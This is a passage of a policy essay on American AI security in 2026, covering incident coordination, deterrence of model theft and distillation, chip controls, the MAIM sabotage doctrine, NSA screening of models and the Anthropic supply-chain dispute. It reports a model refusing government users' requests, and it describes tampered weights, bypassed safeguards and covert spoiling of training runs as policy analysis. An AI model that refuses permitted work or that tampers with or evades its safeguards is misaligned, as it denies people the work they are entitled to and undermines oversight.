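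The pharmacist's complaint will probably sound like a report of a faulty product. No patient data has leaked, so rules on health record breaches may not apply, and a duty to report cyber incidents doesn't help while nobody realises one has happened. The military unit is better off because NSPM-11 treats degraded performance as an AI incident whatever the cause.

Once the vendor discovers the altered file, the FBI, CISA, the Pentagon and the NSA could all want the same records and the same three engineers at once. The FBI's aims may also conflict with the hospital's. An agent might want to leave the spy's access open for a few days to identify the spy, while the hospital wants it closed immediately. Michael's reporting system is meant for AI laboratories, so it may not cover a vendor that only adapts a laboratory's model.

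The warning could easily fail to reach the vendor's other customers. The vendor knows who they are but has a commercial reason to say little. The Pentagon has less reason to hide the problem but may classify what it learns. Gold Eagle is set up to handle software flaws, but here the spy changed only the weights and the software is sound.

No single order could remove the bad update from both the private hospital and the military unit. President Trump told CISA to issue binding directives, but these apply only to civilian federal agencies. The hospital can go back to the previous version if it kept a copy. The unit may have to wait for approval before the vendor changes anything, because of the same rule that should have made the bad update harder to install.

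If the vendor also sells to British hospitals and an allied army, CISA could warn Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the NSA could warn GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that the NCSC is part of. The British might then receive two accounts and be able to share only the less detailed one with a hospital.

The cheapest improvement would be for one agency to accept reports of any AI system that behaves strangely, whatever the cause, and to issue an unclassified warning within hours. The agency would not need to direct the investigation.

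### Britain, Singapore and Australia

Other governments have dealt with similar problems in ordinary cybersecurity. Heiding and Inglis draw on a 2025 Belfer Center study that found no single arrangement suits every country, but they recommend three practices to the United States.

Britain's Industry 100 scheme brings experienced people from business into government to advise officials on cybersecurity. They work part-time with the NCSC while their employers continue to pay them. Applied to AI, the scheme could let engineers who are still training models at a company explain to officials what a corrupted model looks like. Their employers might also learn about government plans before competitors do, so officials would have to choose people from several companies and limit what each person sees.

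Singapore puts its response teams under the ministry for digital development rather than a security or defence ministry. In 2018 hackers stole the personal details of about 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, the country's largest group of public health institutions. The Cyber Security Agency coordinated the government's response and sent technical staff to help the rest of the health sector. The separate privacy regulator later fined SingHealth and its technology supplier a total of 1 million Singapore dollars. One government body can therefore help a breached organisation while another punishes it.

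The Australian Signals Directorate responds to cyber incidents and has no legal enforcement powers. According to Heiding and Inglis, a protocol also protects critical infrastructure companies from liability for consumer negligence while they respond to an incident. They think this encourages companies to report problems instead of containing them quietly.

Heiding and Inglis describe Australia as following Singapore's approach, but Australia differs in using an intelligence agency, the Signals Directorate, which is its counterpart to the NSA. Britain's NCSC is also part of an intelligence agency. Companies in Australia and Britain evidently do ask intelligence agencies for help, so separating help from punishment may matter more than separating civilians from intelligence officers.

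By that test, the American task force is badly designed for receiving reports. Ferguson leads an agency that can take companies to court, and Michael's department buys AI from the same laboratories and has been in a dispute with one of them. Clayton's office cannot prosecute, but Clayton shares the task force's leadership with people who could use a company's admissions against it. A written rule that reports go only to people without enforcement or purchasing duties would take almost nothing to adopt.

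Singapore's experience may be hard to copy in other respects, because it is a small country with a strong central government, where a few officials can know all the key people. The United States has thousands of hospitals, many of which have no AI specialist to send to a meeting or call when something goes wrong.

### Does coordination work?

Creating a coordinator doesn't ensure that a president will put the coordinator in charge. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it was unclear who was responsible for carrying out the national cyber strategy. Congress responded by creating the post of national cyber director. Yet Executive Order 14409 mostly gives the director a right to be consulted, while the Treasury leads the clearinghouse and the NSA decides which models are dangerous.

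Information sharing has also been hard to sustain. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the volume of threat data shared through CISA's automated system fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022. CISA had no adequate plan for recruiting and keeping participants. Gold Eagle and the task force's reporting system also depend on participants' willingness to share information.

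*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, argues that voluntary sharing between AI laboratories and the government already faces obstacles and will probably become less adequate as companies have more to lose by being open. It recommends that officials prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case the voluntary approach fails. By its account, private companies own almost 94% of the computing power for AI in the United States, so the government can learn very little about frontier AI without their help. The report offers an argument about what coordination needs, but it does not test whether coordination works.

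Egan and colleagues would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, with a working group run jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office. That would put technical staff in charge of technical judgements. But warning hospitals is a different job from testing models, and CISA has the contacts for it. Geller (2026) writes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" when President Trump announced the task force. If that doesn't change, the agency most likely to hear from the pharmacist will not be working with the officials who hear from the laboratories.

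The companies may lead much of the work. Vinh Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, expects Clayton to let the six signatories form a self-regulatory organisation that sets safety specifications and standards for responding to incidents. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar organisation that regulates stockbrokers. Nguyen points out that the stockbrokers' regulator is credible partly because it has thousands of members and an independent board. Six companies writing their own rules would have neither a large membership nor an independent board.

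Nguyen would therefore admit hospitals, banks and public-interest groups as another class of members, and have a national laboratory or research centre tell the organisation what the security agencies most need it to measure. This would also help with the hypothetical update, since a body made up only of laboratories would have no reason to hear from the vendor or its customers. But the vendor might not join, and the organisation would have no power over companies that aren't members.

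The strongest reason to have a single leader is that people need to know whom to call in the first few hours of an incident. Standards, testing and prosecution can stay with the agencies that already handle them, as long as officials decide in advance who sends the warning. Egan and colleagues recommend regular exercises that bring together government, companies and non-profit groups, and a formal review after each real incident. The Cyber Safety Review Board was set up for such reviews, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Exercises are easier to arrange, and a hospital pharmacist, a supply officer, a software vendor and the agencies in the table could probably find most of the gaps in an afternoon.

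## What diplomacy, deterrence and export controls can contribute

Better security and faster warnings help a laboratory under attack, but a government may also try to deter states from attacking by persuading them that an attack isn't worth it. Diplomats can recruit other countries to the effort, and export controls can reduce what a thief gains from a stolen model.

### Making attacks fail and making them costly

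Deterrence by denial discourages attacks by making them likely to fail. It requires hardened systems, and attackers have to know or suspect how well protected those systems are. Deterrence by punishment threatens attackers with retaliation even if they succeed, which takes more preparation. The victim has to identify the attacker (attribution), say in advance which acts will bring a response, and convince attackers that the response will come.

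Suppose, with invented figures, that a stolen model is worth $2 billion to a foreign state, and that each attempt to steal it costs $100 million and succeeds 30% of the time. The state then gains $500 million per attempt on average. Security that cut the success rate to 4% would turn this into a loss of $20 million. Punishment could also remove the gain, but if the victim identifies the culprit in 40% of attempts and responds in a quarter of those cases, only one attempt in ten is punished, so the penalty has to cost the attacker more than $5 billion. If the victim responded in three quarters of those cases, a penalty of about $1.7 billion would be enough, so a country with a reputation for following through can deter theft with much smaller penalties.

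Defenders can use denial without knowing who is attacking. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic added safeguards against distillation in October 2026, including one that stops users from altering the record of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning. The same month, two members of Congress proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST write voluntary guidance on such defences. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps researchers.

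Denial works less well for ideas. RAND points out that the insights behind better models are often compact and easy to transfer, so they can leak in many ways. Even if a guard stops an employee from carrying out a drive full of weights, the employee can still remember a better training method.

### Should the United States make a threat?

*AI Security Priorities* argues that the United States does too little to deter attacks on frontier models by threatening punishment. Private companies own most of these models, and the government has made no clear commitment about how it would respond if a foreign state stole or sabotaged one. Adversaries may therefore expect no consequences. If the government then responds anyway, it escalates the conflict without having prevented the attack.

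The agenda proposes a detailed, largely secret deterrence policy for officials and a short public declaration that leaves the exact response open. The experts who ranked its priorities placed a deterrence strategy among the ten most important but not among the ten most cost-effective, a ranking that also accounts for difficulty. Three contributors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI security for laboratories and governments, but the agenda's disclosure statement does not list a deterrence strategy among the recommendations that are good for Irregular's business.

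In *America's Endangered AI*, Heiding and Inglis propose that Congress and the president declare large-scale theft of AI intellectual property a "strategic attack" and threaten responses ranging from sanctions and tighter export controls to cyber operations that disrupt the adversary's infrastructure. This threat might be more credible to an adversary than a vague warning, but it would also be harder for a president to back out of.

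Neither declaration would do much about a theft that nobody discovers, and the prospect of punishment gives a spy another reason to be careful. Since nobody can recall stolen weights, protecting them must rely mostly on preventing theft.

Slow attribution is a bigger problem for a firm threat of retaliation than for a vague one. *AI Security Priorities* says that American agencies usually identify who is behind a major cyber operation but find it harder to prove this in public. Courts can also reverse their findings. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage, but a judge later acquitted him of it, and a president who had promised automatic retaliation might have punished Beijing before the acquittal. Hugging Face did not know for days that the agents in its systems belonged to an American company.

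Retaliation can also start a larger conflict. If the United States responded to the theft of a model by disrupting a power grid, the other government might take this as the start of a war and respond with a similar attack. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that researchers work out in advance which level of response suits theft, sabotage or the coercion of staff. Basing the response on the type of act seems more useful than setting a threshold based on scale, since copying one file of weights could do more harm than asking a chatbot 16 million questions.

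Another difficulty is that the defending states spy too. Rosen and Covino, for example, want American intelligence to track rival countries' models and researchers. If copying a frontier model is a strategic attack, an American agency that copied a Chinese model to study it would be committing one. American officials traditionally distinguish spying for national security from stealing for companies. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2015 that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, but the agreement did not cover ordinary espionage.

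This distinction is hard to apply to a model that both an army and a start-up can use. A declaration limited to commercial theft and sabotage would be more consistent with the United States' own conduct. But it would exempt a spy service that kept a stolen model for its own hackers, which may be the most dangerous thief. The strongest case is for a declared response to sabotage that endangers lives, because the damage is visible and the defending states can more easily promise not to commit such sabotage themselves.

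### Washington's response to distillation

The US government is testing a response to distillation, a problem it can partly observe. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models in a memorandum, NSTM-4. The office promised to share information with companies, help them develop defences and "explore" ways to hold the culprits accountable, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about three Chinese laboratories, and it sent Beijing a formal message.

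The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before the memorandum, according to CNAS (2026). The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine who has extracted capabilities from closed American models and who supplied the fraudulent accounts. Officials would publish a list of attackers and decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. The president could also freeze their assets. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031, if Congress provided the money.

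The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the first assessment would be due that July, more than two and a half years after the campaigns began.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines an attack broadly. The definition covers unauthorised querying to train another model if the person gets around access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid such training. Any foreign person who does this counts as an "entity of concern", whatever their country, so a Canadian student who trained a small model on a chatbot's answers could fit the definition. Because the definition concerns querying, it apparently would not cover a spy who broke in and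 copied the weights.

*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that critics want Congress to limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. Companies write their own terms of service and can change them, so those terms are a poor basis for federal sanctions. The critics also want a public summary of the evidence against each organisation on the list. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) calls the bill a strong starting point but proposes changes to protect legitimate research. These changes would also make the bill a better deterrent, since a laboratory that expects to be listed whatever it does has little reason to stop.

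LawAI warns against assuming that distillation is theft. The customer pays for answers and breaks a contract by training on them, but the owner still has the model. Calling distillation theft is also awkward for American AI companies, because writers and artists are suing them for training on their work without permission.

### Accusations without penalties

American officials have made their accusations more specific over time. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. In a September advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, dated the campaigns to at least late 2024, and wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government that knows about a campaign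 hasn't necessarily ordered it, so the phrase might justify a diplomatic protest more easily than retaliation against the state.

Penalties have been slower. The White House kept DeepSeek off the Entity List to avoid raising tensions around President Trump's meeting with Xi, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). As of mid-October, Zhou had found no Entity List action against any Chinese laboratory over distillation. On 20 November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China still recommended that the government penalize illicit extraction. Washington does sometimes act, as it did in October with sanctions over Ding's theft, but those came more than two years after his indictment.

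A president can have good reasons to delay sanctions. Just Security argues that the freedom to delay gives the president leverage, because the government can offer to withhold sanctions if a laboratory stops. Sanctions would also hurt American companies that sell cloud services to Chinese laboratories or have built products on their open-weight models. But the leverage depends on the laboratories believing that sanctions might come, and each accusation without a penalty makes that harder to believe.

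The penalties may also be too small. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that distillation lets rivals stay six to 12 months behind while spending 5% to 10% as much. This is a politician's estimate, but if it is roughly right, copying a model that cost $1 billion saves at least $900 million. The Center for Data Innovation warns that companies may come to treat sanctions as a cost of doing business. The Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is already on the Entity List, yet according to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST judged one of its models the best open-weight model so far at hacking.

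### What chip controls add

Controls on chip exports can make a copied model less useful, though they don't stop anyone from copying it. A thief needs chips to run stolen weights, and a laboratory needs them to train on distilled answers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, published in March 2026, argues that export controls therefore limit how much a laboratory can distil. In a follow-up memo, IAPS asked for further policy on the link between export controls and distillation, to supplement the White House memorandum.

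Export controls on chips also make stealing a model more tempting to a country that can't buy enough chips to train its own, and they may hardly affect a spy service that needs only a few chips to run a stolen model. So tighter controls make strong protection for the weights more important.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills tightening chip-export controls to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The US government was still allowing sales of the previous generation to China case by case. Criticism of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, from both parties helped to win support for the package, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times,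 2026). Doubts about whether Nvidia had obeyed the existing rules therefore partly explain the package's timing.

### What allies can do

A laboratory that American companies have blocked can buy access from a reseller in a third country, where American police can't make arrests. Just Security therefore recommends that the State Department work with allies against these resellers. 何 cites experts who propose that the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and France adopt common rules against state-backed model theft.

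Britain is the obvious first partner, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models. If an employee in London copied an American company's weights, British police would have to make the arrest, and they might need evidence from the FBI within hours. The two governments could agree in advance how to share such evidence. They could also recognise each other's security tests, so that a laboratory with offices in both countries didn't have to pass the same test twice.

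In NSPM-11, President Trump asks the State Department for a strategy on working with allies, which could turn such ideas into commitments. Allies will probably want something in return. The administration's June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models abroad gave them reason to ask whether they would be able to use the models they were helping to protect.

The Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, have so far spoken mainly about attacks using AI. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, the heads of their cybersecurity agencies warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They called for a "whole-of-society response", but most of their advice is for company boards and executives. It includes limiting access, installing patches faster,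 replacing unsupported systems and rehearsing for incidents. These measures would also help protect servers that store model weights. The statement doesn't mention distillation, data poisoning or the theft of models.

| Measure | What it addresses | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum on distillation | Attacks on AI | Issued, without penalties |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Attacks on AI, apparently only distillation | Approved by a committee, not law by mid-November |
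| AI Cyber Defense Act | Distillation, and the use of AI to defend infrastructure | Proposed |
| Chip-export bills | What rivals can build or run | Due to join the annual defence bill |
| Five Eyes statement | Attacks carried out with AI | Published as advice |
| NSPM-11's allied strategy | Possibly both kinds of attack | Ordered in June |

### How protection looks from the other side

In a security dilemma, a state takes steps to protect itself, and a rival sees them as preparation for an attack or for dominance because it can see what the state builds but not what it intends. The rival then takes its own precautions, which alarm the first state for the same reason. Both can end up less safe even if neither meant any harm.

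If the United States builds the secure data centres that Nevo proposed, with government money, vetted staff and no outside access, what American officials might consider a security measure could look to Chinese planners like a secret military project. Those planners could cite an executive order from early in President Trump's second term which, as Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes, declared the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Beijing has also denounced American chip controls as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

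Americans have the same difficulty judging China. The State Council in Beijing wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The House Homeland Security Committee sees this as a plan to make other countries dependent, and fears that Beijing will later raise the price or restrict access. A free Chinese model could be part of such a plan and also be a good product for a company abroad.

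*AI Security Priorities* raises a related problem: publicly naming certain AI systems as strategic assets may show an adversary which ones are valuable and vulnerable. Governments can reduce both problems by choosing their measures carefully. A programme to disable foreign AI projects, like the one in Mahmood's strategy, is plainly a threat. A rule that several employees must approve access to weights threatens nobody, but it would look like part of such a programme if a government announced both as "AI security".

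The idea of an AI race makes the dilemma worse, and some writers reject it. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. If leaders believed this, they would have less reason to fear each other's data centres, but both sides would have to believe it at the same time.

### The argument that sabotage keeps the peace

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argued that states would sabotage AI projects that threatened them. Their concern was superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that got it first might lose control of it and endanger everybody, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Either prospect would give rivals reason to stop the project. *On the Rationality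 of Deterring ASI*, a shorter version of the argument, describes methods from covertly spoiling training runs to physically damaging data centres.

If every major power expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, none should dare to make one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought it could be stable if states took some care, for instance by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

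MAIM conflicts with most other proposals for defending AI, because it works only while the most important AI systems remain vulnerable. If hackers could no longer break into a rival's data centre, a frightened government might turn to missiles. Security against theft conflicts less with MAIM, since a state can make a file hard to copy while leaving the data centre easy to disable. In practice, though, many of the same walls and network controls protect against both theft and sabotage.

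Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. A dangerous training run may look from outside like the training of a better chatbot, whereas a nuclear test is hard to miss. Governments have not agreed on the point at which a project becomes intolerable, so one could cross a limit that only the other had set. Sabotage may also fail, since a laboratory can keep copies of a model elsewhere and start again. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could provoke retaliation whose harm far outweighs the benefit of delaying the project.

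IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives reasons why a country might or might not attack a rival's AI project. If AI improved over months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond, but a sudden breakthrough might take it by surprise. Even a superintelligence would struggle to disable another country's nuclear weapons before that country reacted, partly because the weapons' control systems can be cut off from outside networks. A country that trusted its nuclear deterrent would therefore have less reason to risk war by attacking a rival's data centre.

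Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable countries would be likely to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so policy should aim to make such threats more stable. The forecast is plausible, since Stuxnet was used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the case is weak evidence of how the United States and China would treat each other. MAIM is more convincing as a warning that frightened governments may resort to sabotage than as a plan for keeping relations between them stable.

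### Could rivals agree to spare some systems?

Nuclear history suggests that rivals accept limits when they are vulnerable to each other and share an interest in those limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Rivals would probably reject an agreement that froze the American lead in AI, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

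A promise not to attack certain systems would require less of either side. The best candidates are systems whose failure would also hurt the attacker, such as any AI that helps to interpret warnings of a nuclear attack. If a hacker made such a system report missiles that weren't there, the hacker's own country might be attacked in response. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the two governments have found common ground on a related subject.

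Governments could also promise not to attack the AI systems that hospitals and emergency lines use. In 2015 a UN group that included American, Chinese and Russian experts endorsed a voluntary rule against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine, and Western governments later blamed Russia. A promise about AI could fail in the same way, particularly because armies and hospitals may use the same data centre or adapt the same model. The promise would be easier to apply if it protected functions, such as routing ambulances, instead of particular models.

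Such a promise should cover sabotage but not spying. Victims usually notice when a system stops, so each side would have some chance of catching a breach, while a ban on copying models would be almost impossible to check. Rivals could also share ways to make AI systems safer, though Hatz describes research on nuclear safety which found that sharing gets harder as the technology becomes more complex, because each side has to reveal more about its own systems. They could begin with something simple, such as a telephone line for asking whether the other government knows why a hospital's AI has just failed.

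## How far the national security framing should extend

Someone who accepts that attacks on some AI systems threaten the nation still has to decide where the national security framing should stop. For example, governments could promise each other to spare hospitals' AI without using intelligence agencies and secret rules to protect it at home. In 2026 American officials extended the framing in several directions at once.

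### More systems, more dangers, stronger powers

The national security framing can spread from specific systems, such as the software that guides a drone, to all AI. For example, the name of the NSA's centre for AI security could cover a shop's chatbot, although the centre's mission is limited to national security systems and defence contractors.

The national security framing can also extend from attacks on AI systems to the dangers of what those systems can do. Executive Order 14409 is mostly about models that can hack other computers, and most of the work ministers gave Britain's renamed AI Security Institute concerned attacks carried out with AI. Someone who wants the NSA to stop spies from copying a model may not want the agency to judge whether the model is safe to release.

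Finally, officials can move from advice and contract conditions to orders. A company can ignore advice or decline a contract whose conditions it dislikes, but an order binds everyone it names. If the order is secret, nobody else can object to it.

These kinds of spread can occur separately. Arnold, for example, would give the state strong powers over only a few models. But one kind makes the others easier, so an agency's job can grow without anyone deciding that it should. An agency that gets access to a model to look for tampering can use that access to test how well the model hacks, and can then press the developer not to release it.

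### The NSA and unreleased models

"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through its developer's service, running a copy on government machines, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't say which companies had agreed to provide access.

The NSA has a security reason to examine AI models, because it can't prepare for the hacking abilities of a model it hasn't seen. The agency is also a customer. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, it has experimentally used versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that examines a model and also wants it for its own hackers has a reason to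 delay other people's access.

Officially, developers share unreleased models voluntarily, and the executive order rules out compulsory licensing. According to VandeHei, however, the NSA sometimes slows the release of models, and the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but doesn't name the models, so it is hard to tell whether their developers were following orders or advice.

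Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, objecting that the NSA decides which models need special attention through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Suppose, with invented figures, that the agency tests 50 models a year and two are dangerous. If the benchmark catches both but also flags 10% of the other 48, about five of the seven flagged models are safe. Their developers might be able to explain the mistakes if they could see the results. Publishing the whole benchmark would help people design models to pass it, but the NSA could show a developer's staff with security clearances how their own model did.

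### The pause in code-breaking research

Encryption keeps bank payments and private messages secret by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. VandeHei reports that during 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

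The administration asked three AI companies to pause their cryptography work. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them did, but *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, says that all three had. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography research at AI companies, limits on what customers could do, and a first look at important findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

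Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, which is a concern about AI security. The other worry was that the laboratories or their customers might find ways to break encryption before banks and websites could replace it. That danger comes from what AI can do and would exist even if no spy got into a laboratory.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the restrictions will fail because foreign companies can do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, so such a pause could use up about two thirds of the lead if Chinese researchers worked on the same problems throughout. But the 90-day estimate is for models in general, and the gap in cryptography could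 be larger or smaller. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large technology companies and independent experts also think research controls would harm national security.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagrees. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies do it.

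On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down, telling Lotz that working with the laboratories let them develop technology "at full speed with confidence". This general denial doesn't rule out a request to pause one kind of research, and the agency didn't say whether it had made one. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed that they restrict customers' ability to look for weaknesses in widely used cryptography. There is therefore fairly good evidence of the pause, but its legal basis is unclear.

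### Eighteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. The government had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so Americans lost access too. The law firm called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed nationality checks.

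Ferren explains in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that two discoveries reportedly led to the order. Unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models, and users could sometimes bypass the safeguards on public ones. Unauthorised access is clearly an AI security problem, and bypassing safeguards is partly one. But nationality was a strange basis for the remedy, because Americans can also bypass safeguards and intruders can lie about where they come from.

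The order also took tools away from defenders. Ferren thinks American companies should use advanced models to repair as much software as possible before China has similar models, which estimates put three to eight months away. Eighteen days would be about 7% to 20% of that time. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, makes a similar argument based on the Hugging Face break-in, where American models' safeguards blocked the investigators. Ondrejka would give verified defenders full-strength tools, log everything they do, and create an emergency procedure for verifying new defenders. Ondrejka's company sells planning software to the military and would benefit from easier access, as Ondrejka acknowledges. A spy who stole a verified defender's password could also use the full-strength tools, though the log might help investigators catch the spy.

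The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Lifting it quickly limited the harm, but customers at home and abroad now know that they can suddenly lose access to a model they depend on.

### A supplier as a security risk

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors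 from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The security concern is that an army can't plan operations around a model that may refuse a task. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad.

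But the company had stated its limits openly, and the 2018 law at issue defines supply-chain risk mainly through acts such as sabotage, extracting data and maliciously adding unwanted functions, although it also covers "otherwise" manipulating a product. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors unsure of their position. The case also exposes an ambiguity in defining integrity as a system doing what its owner intends, because Claude may be following Anthropic's intentions rather than the Pentagon's when it refuses an officer's request.

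At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true, but it applies equally to the companies whose systems the Pentagon had agreed that month to put on its classified networks, so it is no reason to exclude one company in particular.

The government also narrowed its position in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said the designation let contractors use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A contractor could also use it to write software for a Pentagon national security system, unless the department separately forbade that. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon,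 was already using Mythos in April. These exceptions make it hard to argue that the models were too dangerous for contractors to use.

Judges have disagreed from the start. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the measure before it. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

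In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon and argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. But Thayer agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported regulation. The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand, but they explained the dispute in opposite ways. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s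 Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

| Case | How the framing spread | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA access and screening | To all models, and to what they can do | Voluntary on paper, but VandeHei reports rejected models |
| Pause in cryptography research | To mathematics that AI might discover | Stricter rules under consideration |
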